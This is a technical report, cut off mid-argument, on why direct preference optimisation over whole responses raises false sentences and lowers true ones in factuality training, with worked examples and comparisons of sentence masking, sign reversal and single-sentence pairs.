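# Sentence-level factuality supervision and response-level preference learning: why DPO on whole responses penalises correct sentences

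## How preference training works and how the factuality of a response is scored

Factuality training fine-tunes a language model to make fewer false statements. It commonly uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one with a larger share of true content than the other, and makes the more truthful response more probable relative to the less truthful one. The usual algorithm is direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a simpler way to train on human preferences, and other researchers soon applied it to factual accuracy.

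DPO applies one judgement to a whole response, but factual errors are usually confined to single sentences or parts of sentences, with true statements around them. Both the preferred and the rejected response in a pair therefore usually contain a mix of true and false statements. The debate over sentence-level supervision is about how much harm it does to judge such responses as a whole, and whether labelling each sentence separately fixes the problem.

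### How a language model gives a text a probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever text follows it so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a response, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a complete response is the product of these steps:

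$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it, and $\pi$ is the model. The product of several hundred probabilities below one is tiny and awkward to handle, so in practice people take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A response's log-probability is therefore a sum with one term per token, and grouping those terms by sentence doesn't change the total.

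Neither this procedure nor the ordinary pre-training objective tests whether a statement is true. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that almost always answers "idk, probably Paris?" is nearly always right, but its loss is very high whenever the training text words the answer differently. The loss is likely to be much lower for a model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many places, even Antarctica.

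A long response involves many such draws, and some of them go wrong. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) measured this by having people check biographies line by line. The ChatGPT of the time wrote biographies of about eight sentences containing about 35 separate pieces of information, and Wikipedia supported 58% of them. Supported and unsupported information was mixed in 40% of its sentences. Accuracy fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. It also fell towards the end of each biography in all three systems they examined. They suggest that the decline within biographies occurs because the openings tend to cover facts such as nationality and profession, which appear often in pre-training text, and because an early mistake leads to later ones.

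Those systems are old now, but a somewhat more accurate model still has the same problem. If each claim in a 35-claim biography has a 95% chance of being true, and the claims are independent (an unrealistic assumption), the whole biography will be free of false claims about one time in six.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Each example in preference training consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses. A judge, which can be a person or a program, has marked one response as better. This is the preferred response, $y_w$ (w for "win"), and the other is the rejected response, $y_l$ (l for "lose").

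Before DPO, the standard way to use such pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has two steps after supervised fine-tuning. First, engineers train a reward model, a separate network that outputs a score $r(x,y)$ for any response. They use the Bradley–Terry assumption that the probability of $y_w$ beating $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Second, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the language model to increase the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty keeps the language model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

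This works, but it requires training several networks and sampling from the model throughout training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a reliable reward model is hard to train, and that a poor one can badly distort what the language model learns. The standard reward is also a single number per response, so the problem of judging responses only as a whole predates DPO.

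Rafailov and colleagues removed the reward model with a piece of algebra. The problem "maximise reward minus $\beta$ times the distance from the starting model" has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In words, the best model takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. The term $Z(x)$ rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. Turn the equation around and the reward becomes a function of the model:

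$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopelessly expensive. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model at all:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

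The symbols, in words:

- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\theta$ stands for its weights.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts.
- $\rho(y)$ is the log-ratio of a text $y$, which equals the logarithm of $\pi_\theta$ divided by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is positive if training has made a text more probable than it was at the start, and negative if training has made it less probable.
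- $\beta$ (beta) is a constant that the engineer picks. It comes from the penalty in the older method, and a small value means that the model has to move further from the reference model to lower the loss by the same amount.
- Everything inside the outer brackets of $\sigma$ is the margin: the preferred response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's, times beta.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset.

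At the first step of training the two models are identical, so both log-ratios and the margin are zero, $\sigma$ gives one half, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose beta is 0.1 and, after some training, the preferred response has a log-ratio of +5 and the rejected one has −15. The margin is then 2 and the loss has dropped to 0.13. Log-ratios of −5 and −25 would give the same loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between them.

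Each training step follows the gradient of this loss, pushing the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down. Both pushes are multiplied by a weight that is large when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round and shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the model could degenerate. Each pair has a single weight, however long the responses are and whatever they contain.

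The original DPO experiments covered sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, where it is natural to judge a text as a whole. It is less obvious what it means for one biography to be "truer" than another when both contain correct and incorrect statements. To make preference pairs from such biographies, someone has to give each one a factuality score.

### Scoring the factuality of a response

The standard way to score a response's factuality is to split it into sentences or claims (single checkable statements), check each one against some evidence, and report the share that passes. This share is the response's factual precision.

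FActScore, the measure that Min and colleagues built, uses claims. In the first step, a language model or a human annotator breaks the response into short statements with one piece of information each. In the second, a checker compares each statement with a knowledge source and marks it as supported or not. The score of a response $y$ is

$$f(y) = \frac{S(y)}{N(y)}$$

where $N(y)$ is the number of claims in the response and $S(y)$ is the number of those that the knowledge source (Wikipedia, for biographies) supports. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts that it actually answers.

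A response's factuality score depends on whether claims or whole sentences are scored. Tian and colleagues use an invented biography in which Yo-Yo Ma, "born in 1951 in Paris, France, is a renowned flutist". The city is right, but the year and the instrument are wrong. Scored by claims, the sentence gets one out of three. Scored as a whole, it is false, and the correct city gets no credit.

Min and colleagues state the definition's three assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims count equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions, which is largely why this literature uses so many of them. Equal weighting still produces odd results, since a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong profession.

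Human checking cost about four dollars per biography, far too much for building training sets, so the same team automated it. Their program retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim and prompts a language model to answer "True or False?". In its best configurations, the estimated score for a system came within two percentage points of the human one. An accurate average does not guarantee accurate labels for individual claims, however, because wrong passes and wrong failures can offset each other. ChatGPT was better at checking individual claims, but its mistakes were mostly passing claims that it should have failed, so a weaker checker with balanced errors sometimes gave a more accurate total.

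A response can also score higher on any measure of precision by making fewer, safer claims. A biography with 20 true claims and 10 false ones scores 67%, but it would score 100% if it kept only four of the true ones. Min and colleagues note that their measure does not account for recall, meaning how much of the relevant information a response covers, and does not penalise a model that often declines to answer. One of their examples is a short biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but does not explain how she became queen after being excluded from the succession. In their comparison of open models with 7 billion parameters, Alpaca and Vicuna both scored around 40%, though Vicuna's biographies held about 46 claims each and Alpaca's about 17. They recommend reporting the number of claims and the refusal rate alongside the score.

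### From claim scores to preference pairs

An automatic scorer can replace the human judge in DPO. Three papers from 2023 and 2024 established this approach. All three used Llama models from 2023, so their absolute scores are out of date, but later work adopted their method of building preference pairs.

The first is FactTune, the method of Tian and colleagues. They used Llama-1-7B to generate ten short biographies of each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. GPT-3.5 extracted the claims from each response. One version of the method then checked each claim against Wikipedia with the FActScore procedure. The other version used no outside evidence. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama-1-7B answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers in the largest matching group. In both versions, a response's score was the average over its claims.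 They then compared every pair of responses to the same prompt and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. Ten biographies make 45 pairs per person, so roughly 13,000 in all, minus ties. At 7 billion parameters, the Wikipedia version cut the share of false claims by 58% on biographies and 40% on medical questions, compared with Llama-2-chat.

The version without outside evidence raised precision even though its responses contained fewer true claims. On Llama-1 biographies, precision rose from 57% for the fine-tuned starting model to 78%, mostly because false claims fell from 12.2 to 2.9 per biography. True claims fell from 13.8 to 10.6. The Wikipedia version did much better, reaching 81% precision with slightly more true claims than the starting model.

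Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, designed factual training to fit within general instruction training, where many prompts, such as a request for a bedtime story, have no factual answer to check. Their 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model sorted prompts by whether they called for facts, then generated four responses to each factual prompt. A smaller model split these into claims, and another small model checked each claim against ten retrieved Wikipedia passages. The response with the highest share of correct claims became the preferred response, and the one with the lowest share became the rejected response. The researchers dropped pairs whose responses differed too much in how well they followed the instruction, so that the remaining pairs would mainly teach factuality. They also tried a checker that worked on whole sentences, but its ranking of responses agreed less well with human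 annotators than the claim-based ranking did (rank correlation of 0.25 against 0.34).

Lin and colleagues' full method scored 47.9 on FActScore for biographies, 5.6 points above the 42.3 of standard alignment, with no loss in instruction-following. Only part of this gain came from the factuality pairs, because Lin and colleagues also changed the supervised fine-tuning that comes before DPO. Adding the pairs raised the score by 2.6 points with the ordinary fine-tuning and by 1.6 points with the changed version.

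A pilot experiment in the same paper helps to explain why researchers keep sampling both responses from the model itself. Lin and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B to prefer the more accurate biographies written by a model with access to retrieved documents over its own unaided output, and its FActScore fell from 35.7 to 23.5. When both responses came from the unaided model and were ranked by FActScore, the score rose from 37.9 to 41.6. Lin and colleagues attribute the fall to unfamiliar facts in the retrieved material, which they say taught the model to produce unfamiliar-looking statements whether or not it had any basis for them.

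Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, replaced outside evidence with the model's own ratings. The model produced 30 responses to each prompt. GPT-3.5 again extracted the claims and turned them into questions, and the model then rated the probability that each claim was true. Without training, the model gave overconfident ratings, so they first tuned it on about 2.5 million true-or-false examples built from questions with known answers. They averaged the ratings over each response and ranked the 30. For Llama2-7B, the top half became preferred responses and the bottom half rejected ones, which makes up to 225 pairs per prompt. That model's biography FActScore rose from 40.5 to 46.5. False claims per biography also rose, from 12.7 to 14.4, but true claims rose more, from 8.8 to 12.1.

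These methods use different fact-checkers and pick pairs differently, but all of them score every claim in each response, average the scores into one number, and use that number to decide which response is better. They pass only that decision to DPO, so the size of the gap between the scores is lost. In FactTune, a pair of biographies scoring 61% and 60% enters the loss in the same way as a pair scoring 90% and 10%.

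A larger problem is that the preference pair discards the claim labels. Suppose two biographies contain 30 claims each, with 21 true claims in the first and 12 in the second. The first becomes the preferred response despite its nine false claims, and the second becomes the rejected response despite its 12 true ones. The scorer has already labelled each of these claims, at some expense, but the DPO loss doesn't use the labels. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later built on the idea of keeping such labels at the sentence level.

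## Why a loss on whole responses raises false sentences and lowers true ones

Once the claim labels are gone, DPO trains only on two responses and a label for which is better. Gu and colleagues argue that this makes the false sentences in the preferred response more probable and the true sentences in the rejected response less probable. Their argument, a line of algebra and a few sentences of explanation, is right about the direction in which the loss pushes each sentence's probability but overstates the size of the change.

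### From responses to sentences

Take a response $y$ made of $N$ sentences, $s_1$ to $s_N$. Its probability is a product over tokens, so it is also a product over sentences, each with a probability that depends on the prompt and on the sentences before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})$$

Take logarithms and subtract the same quantity for the reference model, and the log-ratio of the response becomes the total of the log-ratios of its sentences:

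$$\rho(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho(s_i), \qquad \rho(s_i) = \log \pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})$$

This equality is exact. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the token-level version, in which each token's reward is beta times its log-ratio and the response's reward is the sum of these. The reward is split by sentence here only because fact-checkers can label sentences.

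Each sentence's log-ratio also depends on its context. "He won the Nobel Prize in Physics for 1921" is true after a sentence about Albert Einstein and false after one about Niels Bohr, whose prize was for 1922. DPO changes the probability of the sentence in its training context, and can affect the same sentence elsewhere only through the model's shared weights.

### One coefficient for every sentence

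To see what a training step does, differentiate the loss for a single pair. Write $m$ for the margin, so that the loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$. Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. Beta is a constant and the reference model is frozen, so only the trained model's log-probabilities change with the weights. The chain rule then gives the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derived for whole responses, and substituting the sums over sentences gives

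$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big[\sum_{i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s^w_i \mid x, s^w_{<i}) \;-\; \sum_{j} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s^l_j \mid x, s^l_{<j})\Big]$$

where $s^w_i$ are the sentences of the preferred response and $s^l_j$ those of the rejected one. (An appendix to the original DPO paper prints the argument of $\sigma$ with the opposite sign. The version in its main text is the correct one.)

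Gradient descent raises the log-probability of every sentence in the first sum and lowers that of every sentence in the second. All of them have the same coefficient, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin of the whole pair. No term in the formula depends on whether a sentence is true. Truth affected training only earlier, when the scorer chose the preferred response.

With beta at 0.1, the default in the original DPO experiments, the coefficient takes these values (original arithmetic, like all the worked figures in the rest of this argument that carry no source):

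| Margin | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| −2 (the model ranks the pair the wrong way round) | 0.088 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.0007 |

The ratio between these numbers matters far more than their absolute size, because common optimisers such as AdamW rescale the updates. Once a pair reaches a margin of 2, its gradient has about a quarter of its initial weight, which weakens its helpful and harmful effects alike. If the true sentences in the preferred response have already widened the margin, the pair's effect on the false sentences weakens too.

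In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in maths and coding. They point out that a rejected answer may contain correct intermediate calculations, valid facts and proper formatting, and that DPO penalises these tokens along with the mistake.

### A worked pair

Suppose that both responses have ten sentences. The preferred one has eight true sentences and two false ones, and the rejected one has four true and six false. The loss then acts on them as follows:

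| | True sentences | False sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response (pushed up) | 8, the right way | 2, the wrong way |
| Rejected response (pushed down) | 4, the wrong way | 6, the right way |

DPO pushes six of the 20 sentences (30%) in the wrong direction. Four of those six are true sentences in the rejected response. This pair is good by the field's standards, with a gap of 40 percentage points between the two scores.

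For responses of equal length, let $p_w$ be the share of true sentences in the preferred response and $p_l$ the share in the rejected one. The wrong pushes fall on the false part of the first, $1 - p_w$, and the true part of the second, $p_l$. Averaged over both responses, the share is

$$\text{share pushed the wrong way} = \frac{(1 - p_w) + p_l}{2} = \frac{1 - (p_w - p_l)}{2}$$

The share of sentences pushed the wrong way depends only on the difference in precision between the two responses. It is zero when the difference is 1, which requires a preferred response with no false sentences and a rejected response with no true ones, and it rises towards one half as the difference approaches zero. If two biographies score 90% and 10%, the share is 10%, but if they score 61% and 60%, it is 49.5%. FactTune sets no minimum difference, so it can produce pairs in which wrong pushes are nearly as common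 as right ones.

Some teams select pairs with a larger gap. For its DPO baseline, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) samples ten responses to each prompt and keeps the pair with the largest gap in factual precision, provided the gap exceeds 0.1 and the lengths differ by no more than about 10%. The length rule makes the formula a reasonable approximation there, though the paper's scores count claims, and two texts of equal length may contain different numbers of claims. Training on a pair just above the minimum gap would still push the probability of about 45% of its claims in the wrong direction, raising false ones and lowering true ones.

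Gu and colleagues used a stricter selection, pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of 32 responses to each question, but this still doesn't fully separate true sentences from false ones. When they took the best of 32 responses to their test questions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before training it further, their annotator judged only 76.3% of the sentences to be free of false content. If preferred responses in training are similar, the loss pushes roughly 12% of the sentences in an equal-length pair in the wrong direction, even when every sentence in the rejected response is false. If 20% of the rejected response's sentences are true, the figure is 22%.

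Unequal lengths can make the problem worse. Suppose a preferred response has seven true sentences and three false ones, and a rejected response has 18 true and 12 false. The preferred response is more precise, at 70% against 60%, yet DPO pushes more than half of the sentences, 21 of 40, the wrong way. Such pairs are plausible. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* notes that more factual responses tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements. The paper's length rule has a different purpose, which is to stop DPO from learning to produce much shorter answers.

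These shares count sentences within one pair. The model trains on thousands of pairs, and a correct update from one may cancel a wrong update from another, so the shares don't measure what the model learns overall. They also count every sentence equally, although some sentences contribute more to the gradient than others.

### Equal coefficients, unequal effects

A long sentence has more tokens than a short one, so it adds more terms to the gradient. The more important difference is between tokens. A model computes a raw score for each token in its vocabulary, the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Let $p$ be the probability of the token that actually appears in the training text. As Dutulescu and colleagues derive, raising $\log p$ means pushing that token's logit up with strength $1 - p$ and pushing every other token's logit down with a strength equal to that token's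 own probability. The other probabilities also add up to $1 - p$, so the total size of the push is

$$(1 - p) + (1 - p) = 2(1 - p)$$

The size is 0.02 at $p = 0.99$ and 1.8 at $p = 0.1$, which is 90 times as large. The coefficient $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ multiplies both.

Most tokens in a fluent sentence are easy to predict from the words before them. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens, and the model gives 18 of them a probability of 0.98 and the other two, say a year and a place, a probability of 0.3. The two uncertain tokens account for about 80% of the total gradient at the logits. So when DPO pushes a sentence down, it acts mostly on the tokens where the model could easily have written something else. In a factual sentence, these tokens often state the facts, although they can also be arbitrary choices of wording.

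When a true statement appears in a rejected response, the loss directly pushes it down much more if the model was uncertain about it than if the model was nearly certain. Likewise, the false sentences in a preferred response that gain most are those the model was uncertain about. Unfortunately, these errors fall where the model's knowledge is shaky, which is where factuality training is supposed to help.

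The protection for confident tokens may also weaken as their probability falls. When DPO pushes a token down from 0.99, the direct push is tiny, but at 0.9 it is ten times larger. When DPO pushes a token up, the push instead shrinks as the probability approaches one.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) give two further results linking low probability to large gradients in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*. They studied GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt, compares their rewards and gives every token in an answer the same credit or blame. Under mild assumptions about the network, they proved that the size of a token's gradient at every layer lies between two multiples of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. When they trained a model on logic puzzles, the size of the gradient over all its weights was also roughly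 proportional to $1 - p$. The proof concerns a weight multiplied by the gradient of a log-probability. DPO's gradient has the same form, so the result should carry over, but they didn't measure it in DPO.

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports the same pattern for GRPO on mathematics, as long as the training responses come from a model close to the current one. With older responses, high-probability tokens dominate instead, because GRPO, unlike DPO, clips (cuts off) the updates of tokens whose probabilities have already changed a lot.

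However, true sentences may become less likely even when the model is sure of them. When Yang and colleagues ran an update using only tokens with a probability below 0.25, the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 changed more than in an update using only the tokens above 0.75. All tokens share the same weights, so the change in a high-probability token depends mostly on the updates for other tokens. In an ordinary training step, slightly less than half of the high-probability tokens that the algorithm was meant to raise actually rose. The small gradients from these tokens still matter, because leaving the tokens out of training made the results on the puzzles much worse.

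This makes the side effects of DPO on factual text hard to predict. Updates to other sentences might lower or raise the probability of a confident, true sentence in a rejected response. The gradient formula gives only the direct effect on each sentence.

### A loss that depends on a difference

DPO widens the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, and pushes less strongly as the gap grows. Gu and colleagues overstate this effect when they write that DPO maximises the probability of the preferred response, so that the probability of a false sentence in it "would be maximized" and the probability of a true sentence in the rejected response would be "minimized".

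Take the worked pair again, and give it the log-ratios from the earlier DPO example, +5 for the preferred response and −15 for the rejected one. Very different changes to the sentences can add up to those totals:

| Log-ratio of each sentence | All sentences in a response move together | Sentences move according to truth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 true, preferred response | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 false, preferred response | +0.5 | −1.5 |
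| 4 true, rejected response | −1.5 | +0.75 |
| 6 false, rejected response | −1.5 | −3 |
| Total, preferred response | +5 | +5 |
| Total, rejected response | −15 | −15 |

In the right-hand column, every true sentence has become more probable and every false one less probable, which is the goal of factuality training. The loss is the same in both columns, so a low DPO loss does not imply that false sentences have become more probable or that true ones have become less probable.

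But nothing in the loss favours the right-hand column either. For a single pair, the loss directly pushes the model towards the left-hand column. There, raising the false sentences in the preferred response supplies one of the 20 units that separate the two log-ratios, and lowering the true sentences in the rejected response supplies six, so over a third of the improvement in the margin comes from unwanted changes. To reach something like the right-hand column, the model has to get its information about truth from elsewhere, and the obvious candidate is the pattern across many pairs.

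The gap can also widen while both responses become less probable. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) explains that the rejected response can dominate because the logarithm is steep near zero, so lowering a small probability changes the log-ratio more than raising it by the same amount. If the two responses together lose probability, other texts gain it, and the DPO loss does not evaluate those texts. In that case, a false sentence in the preferred response may well become less probable, along with the true sentences around it.

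The original claim therefore holds only in a narrower form. At every step, DPO directly pushes a sentence's probability up if the sentence is in the preferred response and down if it is in the rejected one, whether or not the sentence is true. Some of these pushes are wrong unless the preferred response contains only true sentences and the rejected one only false sentences. Whether a sentence's probability ends up higher or lower, and by how much, also depends on the model's confidence, the other sentences in the pair and the rest of the data.

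### Masking, reversing the sign, or changing the pair

With a label for each sentence, one can leave out of the loss the sentences it would push in the wrong direction, or reverse the sign of their terms. A third option is to build pairs of responses that differ in only one sentence, so that the loss pushes no sentence in the wrong direction.

Gu and colleagues chose masking, which deletes the terms for false sentences from the preferred response's sum and the terms for true sentences from the rejected response's sum, while the text stays as context. In the worked pair, 14 sentences remain, eight pushed up and six pushed down. The masked sentences also drop out of the margin, so changes in their probabilities no longer count as progress. Those probabilities can still change, because all the sentences share the model's weights. Masking also wastes some information, because the annotator has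 found two false sentences in the preferred response but training does nothing to discourage them.

Reversing the sign uses every label. All 12 true sentences get a push up and all eight false ones a push down, whichever response they come from. At that point the division into preferred and rejected responses does no work, and one can train on single responses. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, did this for a model that describes images. Human annotators marked segments of 16,000 descriptions as accurate, inaccurate or "analysis", which meant subjective comment that the picture could neither confirm nor refute. With $r$ as the log-ratio of a segment given everything before it, the loss was

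$$-\log \sigma(\beta r) \;\text{ for an accurate segment}, \qquad -\log \sigma(-\beta r) \;\text{ for an inaccurate one}$$

Each segment therefore has its own coefficient, which shrinks once that segment's probability has moved far enough. Under DPO, all segments share one coefficient, which shrinks as the two responses separate, even if a given segment's probability has not moved.

Gunjal and colleagues tried two treatments of the analysis segments. When training ignored them, the share of truthful content rose from 71% to 83% in a human evaluation at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. When training penalised them along with the inaccurate segments, the share was 70%. The researchers suspect this happened because the model tends to end a description with a sentence of analysis, so making that sentence less probable extends the description past what the model can describe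 accurately. The evaluation covered only 50 images, and analysis is not the same as a true statement, but the result is a direct comparison between penalising sentences that aren't false and ignoring them.

FactAlign, one of the systems in the reproduction study *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), applies a related method to text models. It uses a sentence-level version of KTO, which trains on single examples marked as desirable or undesirable instead of pairs.

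The drawback of reversing signs is that it depends heavily on the labels. Suppose that 10% of the labels in the worked pair are wrong, spread evenly over all kinds of sentence, and that the same response still comes out as the preferred one. The expected numbers of sentences are:

| | Right pushes | Wrong pushes | No direct push |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Masking, perfect labels | 14 | 0 | 6 |
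| Masking, 10% wrong | 12.6 | 0.6 | 6.8 |
| Reversed signs, perfect labels | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed signs, 10% wrong | 18 | 2 | 0 |

Masking either keeps a sentence's push or removes it, so if the annotator wrongly labels a true sentence in the preferred response as false, the sentence loses its upward push but is not pushed down. Reversing the sign would push it down, which DPO would not have done. Reversal still makes more correct pushes than masking, so it may be the better choice when labels are very accurate. But with 30% of labels wrong, it would make six wrong pushes, as many as ordinary DPO, while masking would make about two.

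Training a model to make text less likely is also risky in itself. When Rafailov and colleagues left out DPO's fading weight, their summarisation model repeated the word "when" over and over. Gunjal and colleagues' loss keeps a fading weight for each segment, which should limit this problem.

Masking and sign reversal both reduce the amount of text that training pushes down, and this could help by itself. In the worked pair, masking cuts the number of sentences pushed down from ten to six. Dutulescu and colleagues ran a relevant control on a softer kind of mask, which multiplies the penalty on each token of the rejected response by a weight between 0 and 1. They set beta to 0.002, a value so low that ordinary DPO loses almost all its performance. With the weights their method chose, the model averaged 47.8 across 11 benchmarks. It scored 45.7 when every rejected token was given the average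 of those weights, and 44.5 with random weights. Much of the improvement over ordinary DPO therefore came from a weaker penalty overall, and a smaller part came from putting the penalty on the right tokens. The benchmarks tested mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, so the proportions could be different for long factual texts. A fair test of sentence masking would still need to compare it with masking the same number of sentences at random.

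The remaining option is to change the pairs. Suppose that two responses share their first sentences and then diverge, one continuing with a true sentence $s$ and the other with a false sentence $s'$, and that both stop there. The shared sentences have the same context in both responses, so their log-ratios are identical and cancel. The margin becomes

$$m = \beta\,[\rho(s) - \rho(s')]$$

and the gradient contains only the two sentences that differ. This is the one case in which the share of wrong pushes is zero, since what remains of the preferred response is wholly true and what remains of the rejected one is wholly false. The same cancellation works inside a sentence. If one version reads "Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris in 1955" and the other gives 1951, everything before the year drops out.

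The cancellation only covers text before the two responses differ. If both continue with identical sentences afterwards, those sentences follow different words and so have different probabilities. DPO then raises their probability after the true sentence and lowers it after the false one. To avoid this, both responses have to end at the sentence where they differ.

Step-DPO, a method for mathematical reasoning that Dutulescu and colleagues discuss, finds the first wrong step in a solution, keeps the correct steps before it, and contrasts a correct next step with the incorrect one. Someone has to locate the error, by hand or with a strong language model as judge, and then sample new continuations until one is right. A long biography with nine errors would need this done nine times, and the model may never get some of the facts right, however often it tries. A better-informed model could write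 the corrections, but that would bring back the unfamiliar material that lowered factuality in the pilot experiment by Lin and colleagues. The preferred response itself can also become less probable during DPO, which researchers have seen most often when the two responses in a pair are nearly identical.

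## Theoretical objections: averaging over many pairs and learned credit assignment

Across a whole dataset, the incorrect updates from individual pairs could largely cancel out. The model could also learn from many overall judgements which parts of a response earned them, a process called credit assignment. Some theorists argue that learning from judgements of whole responses takes little more data than learning from judgements of every step. All three objections have some merit, but each depends on conditions that factuality pairs only partly meet.

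### When wrong pushes cancel

Take 1,000 pairs like the worked one, with eight true sentences out of ten in the preferred response and four in the rejected one. At the start of training every push has the same coefficient, so it is enough to count them:

| | Pushes up | Pushes down | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| True sentences | 8,000 | 4,000 | +4,000 |
| False sentences | 2,000 | 6,000 | −4,000 |

The net direction is right in both rows. If each push on a true sentence were an independent draw with a two-thirds probability of going up, chance variation would typically shift the total by only about 100. (This and the other worked figures below were calculated for this report unless a source is named.) Even pairs with nearly equal scores help when there are enough of them. Suppose ten-sentence responses score 61% and 60% on average. Over 1,000 pairs, the net push on true sentences is about +100,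 which is no bigger than the noise, but over 13,000 pairs it is more than three times the noise.

However, most of those 12,000 true sentences differ from one another. Raising the probability of a sentence about Marie Curie's birthplace does not directly undo a reduction in the probability of one about Niels Bohr's. The changes cancel only if true sentences have something in common that the weights can represent, such as the model's confidence in what it is writing or a tendency to leave out dates it would likely get wrong. DPO can plausibly strengthen a general trait like that, which may be much of why training on whole responses improves factual precision at all.

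A fact about one person gets much less averaging. Suppose a true fact appears in several independent pairs, always in just one of the two responses, and that this is the preferred response two times out of three. The table gives the chance that it still receives more pushes down than up:

| Pairs containing the fact | Chance of a net push down |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 9 | 14% |
| 25 | 4% |

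When a team keeps only the best and worst response to each question, as Gu and colleagues did, DPO usually pushes the probability of a fact specific to that question up or down once, or not at all. FactTune uses 45 pairs per person, but they all come from the same ten biographies. The fifth-best biography is preferred five times and rejected four times, so the effects on it nearly cancel. The worst biography is rejected in all nine of its pairs, so DPO pushes down the probability of a true sentence that appears only there nine times.

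More data also doesn't help when a true fact tends to appear alongside errors. If the fact appears in 40% of preferred responses and 60% of rejected ones, training on 1,000 pairs pushes its probability up 400 times and down 600 times. With 10,000 pairs, the imbalance is ten times as large.

A small drop in the precision of the surrounding sentences can produce such a pattern, because a true sentence adds only one to its response's count of true sentences. Suppose the average ten-sentence response has six true sentences. A response containing a particular true sentence has $1 + 9q$ true sentences on average, where $q$ is the precision of the other nine. That is below six whenever $q$ is below 56%. In a biography with 35 claims and the same average precision, the threshold is 59%, so responses containing a particular true claim are below average if the precision of their other claims is just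 over one percentage point lower than usual. Details about obscure parts of someone's career seem likely to follow this pattern, since a model that attempts them will probably get some right and make others up.

### When DPO raises a response's probability

Counting every push equally works only at the start, because the coefficients change as the model learns. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a rule that also covers later steps. It compares two numbers for a response $y$. The true winning probability, $P_w(y)$, is the chance that the judge prefers $y$ to an opponent, averaged over the opponents it meets in the data. The model-implied winning probability, $P_{w,\theta}(y)$, is the same average computed from the model's own log-ratios, with $\sigma(\beta[\rho(y)-\rho(y')])$ as the chance of beating opponent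 $y'$. After one small gradient step,

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) > \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) \quad \text{if} \quad P_w(y) > P_{w,\theta}(y)$$

and the probability falls if the inequality runs the other way. The change in the log-ratio is roughly proportional to the gap between the two numbers and to how often $y$ appears in the data.

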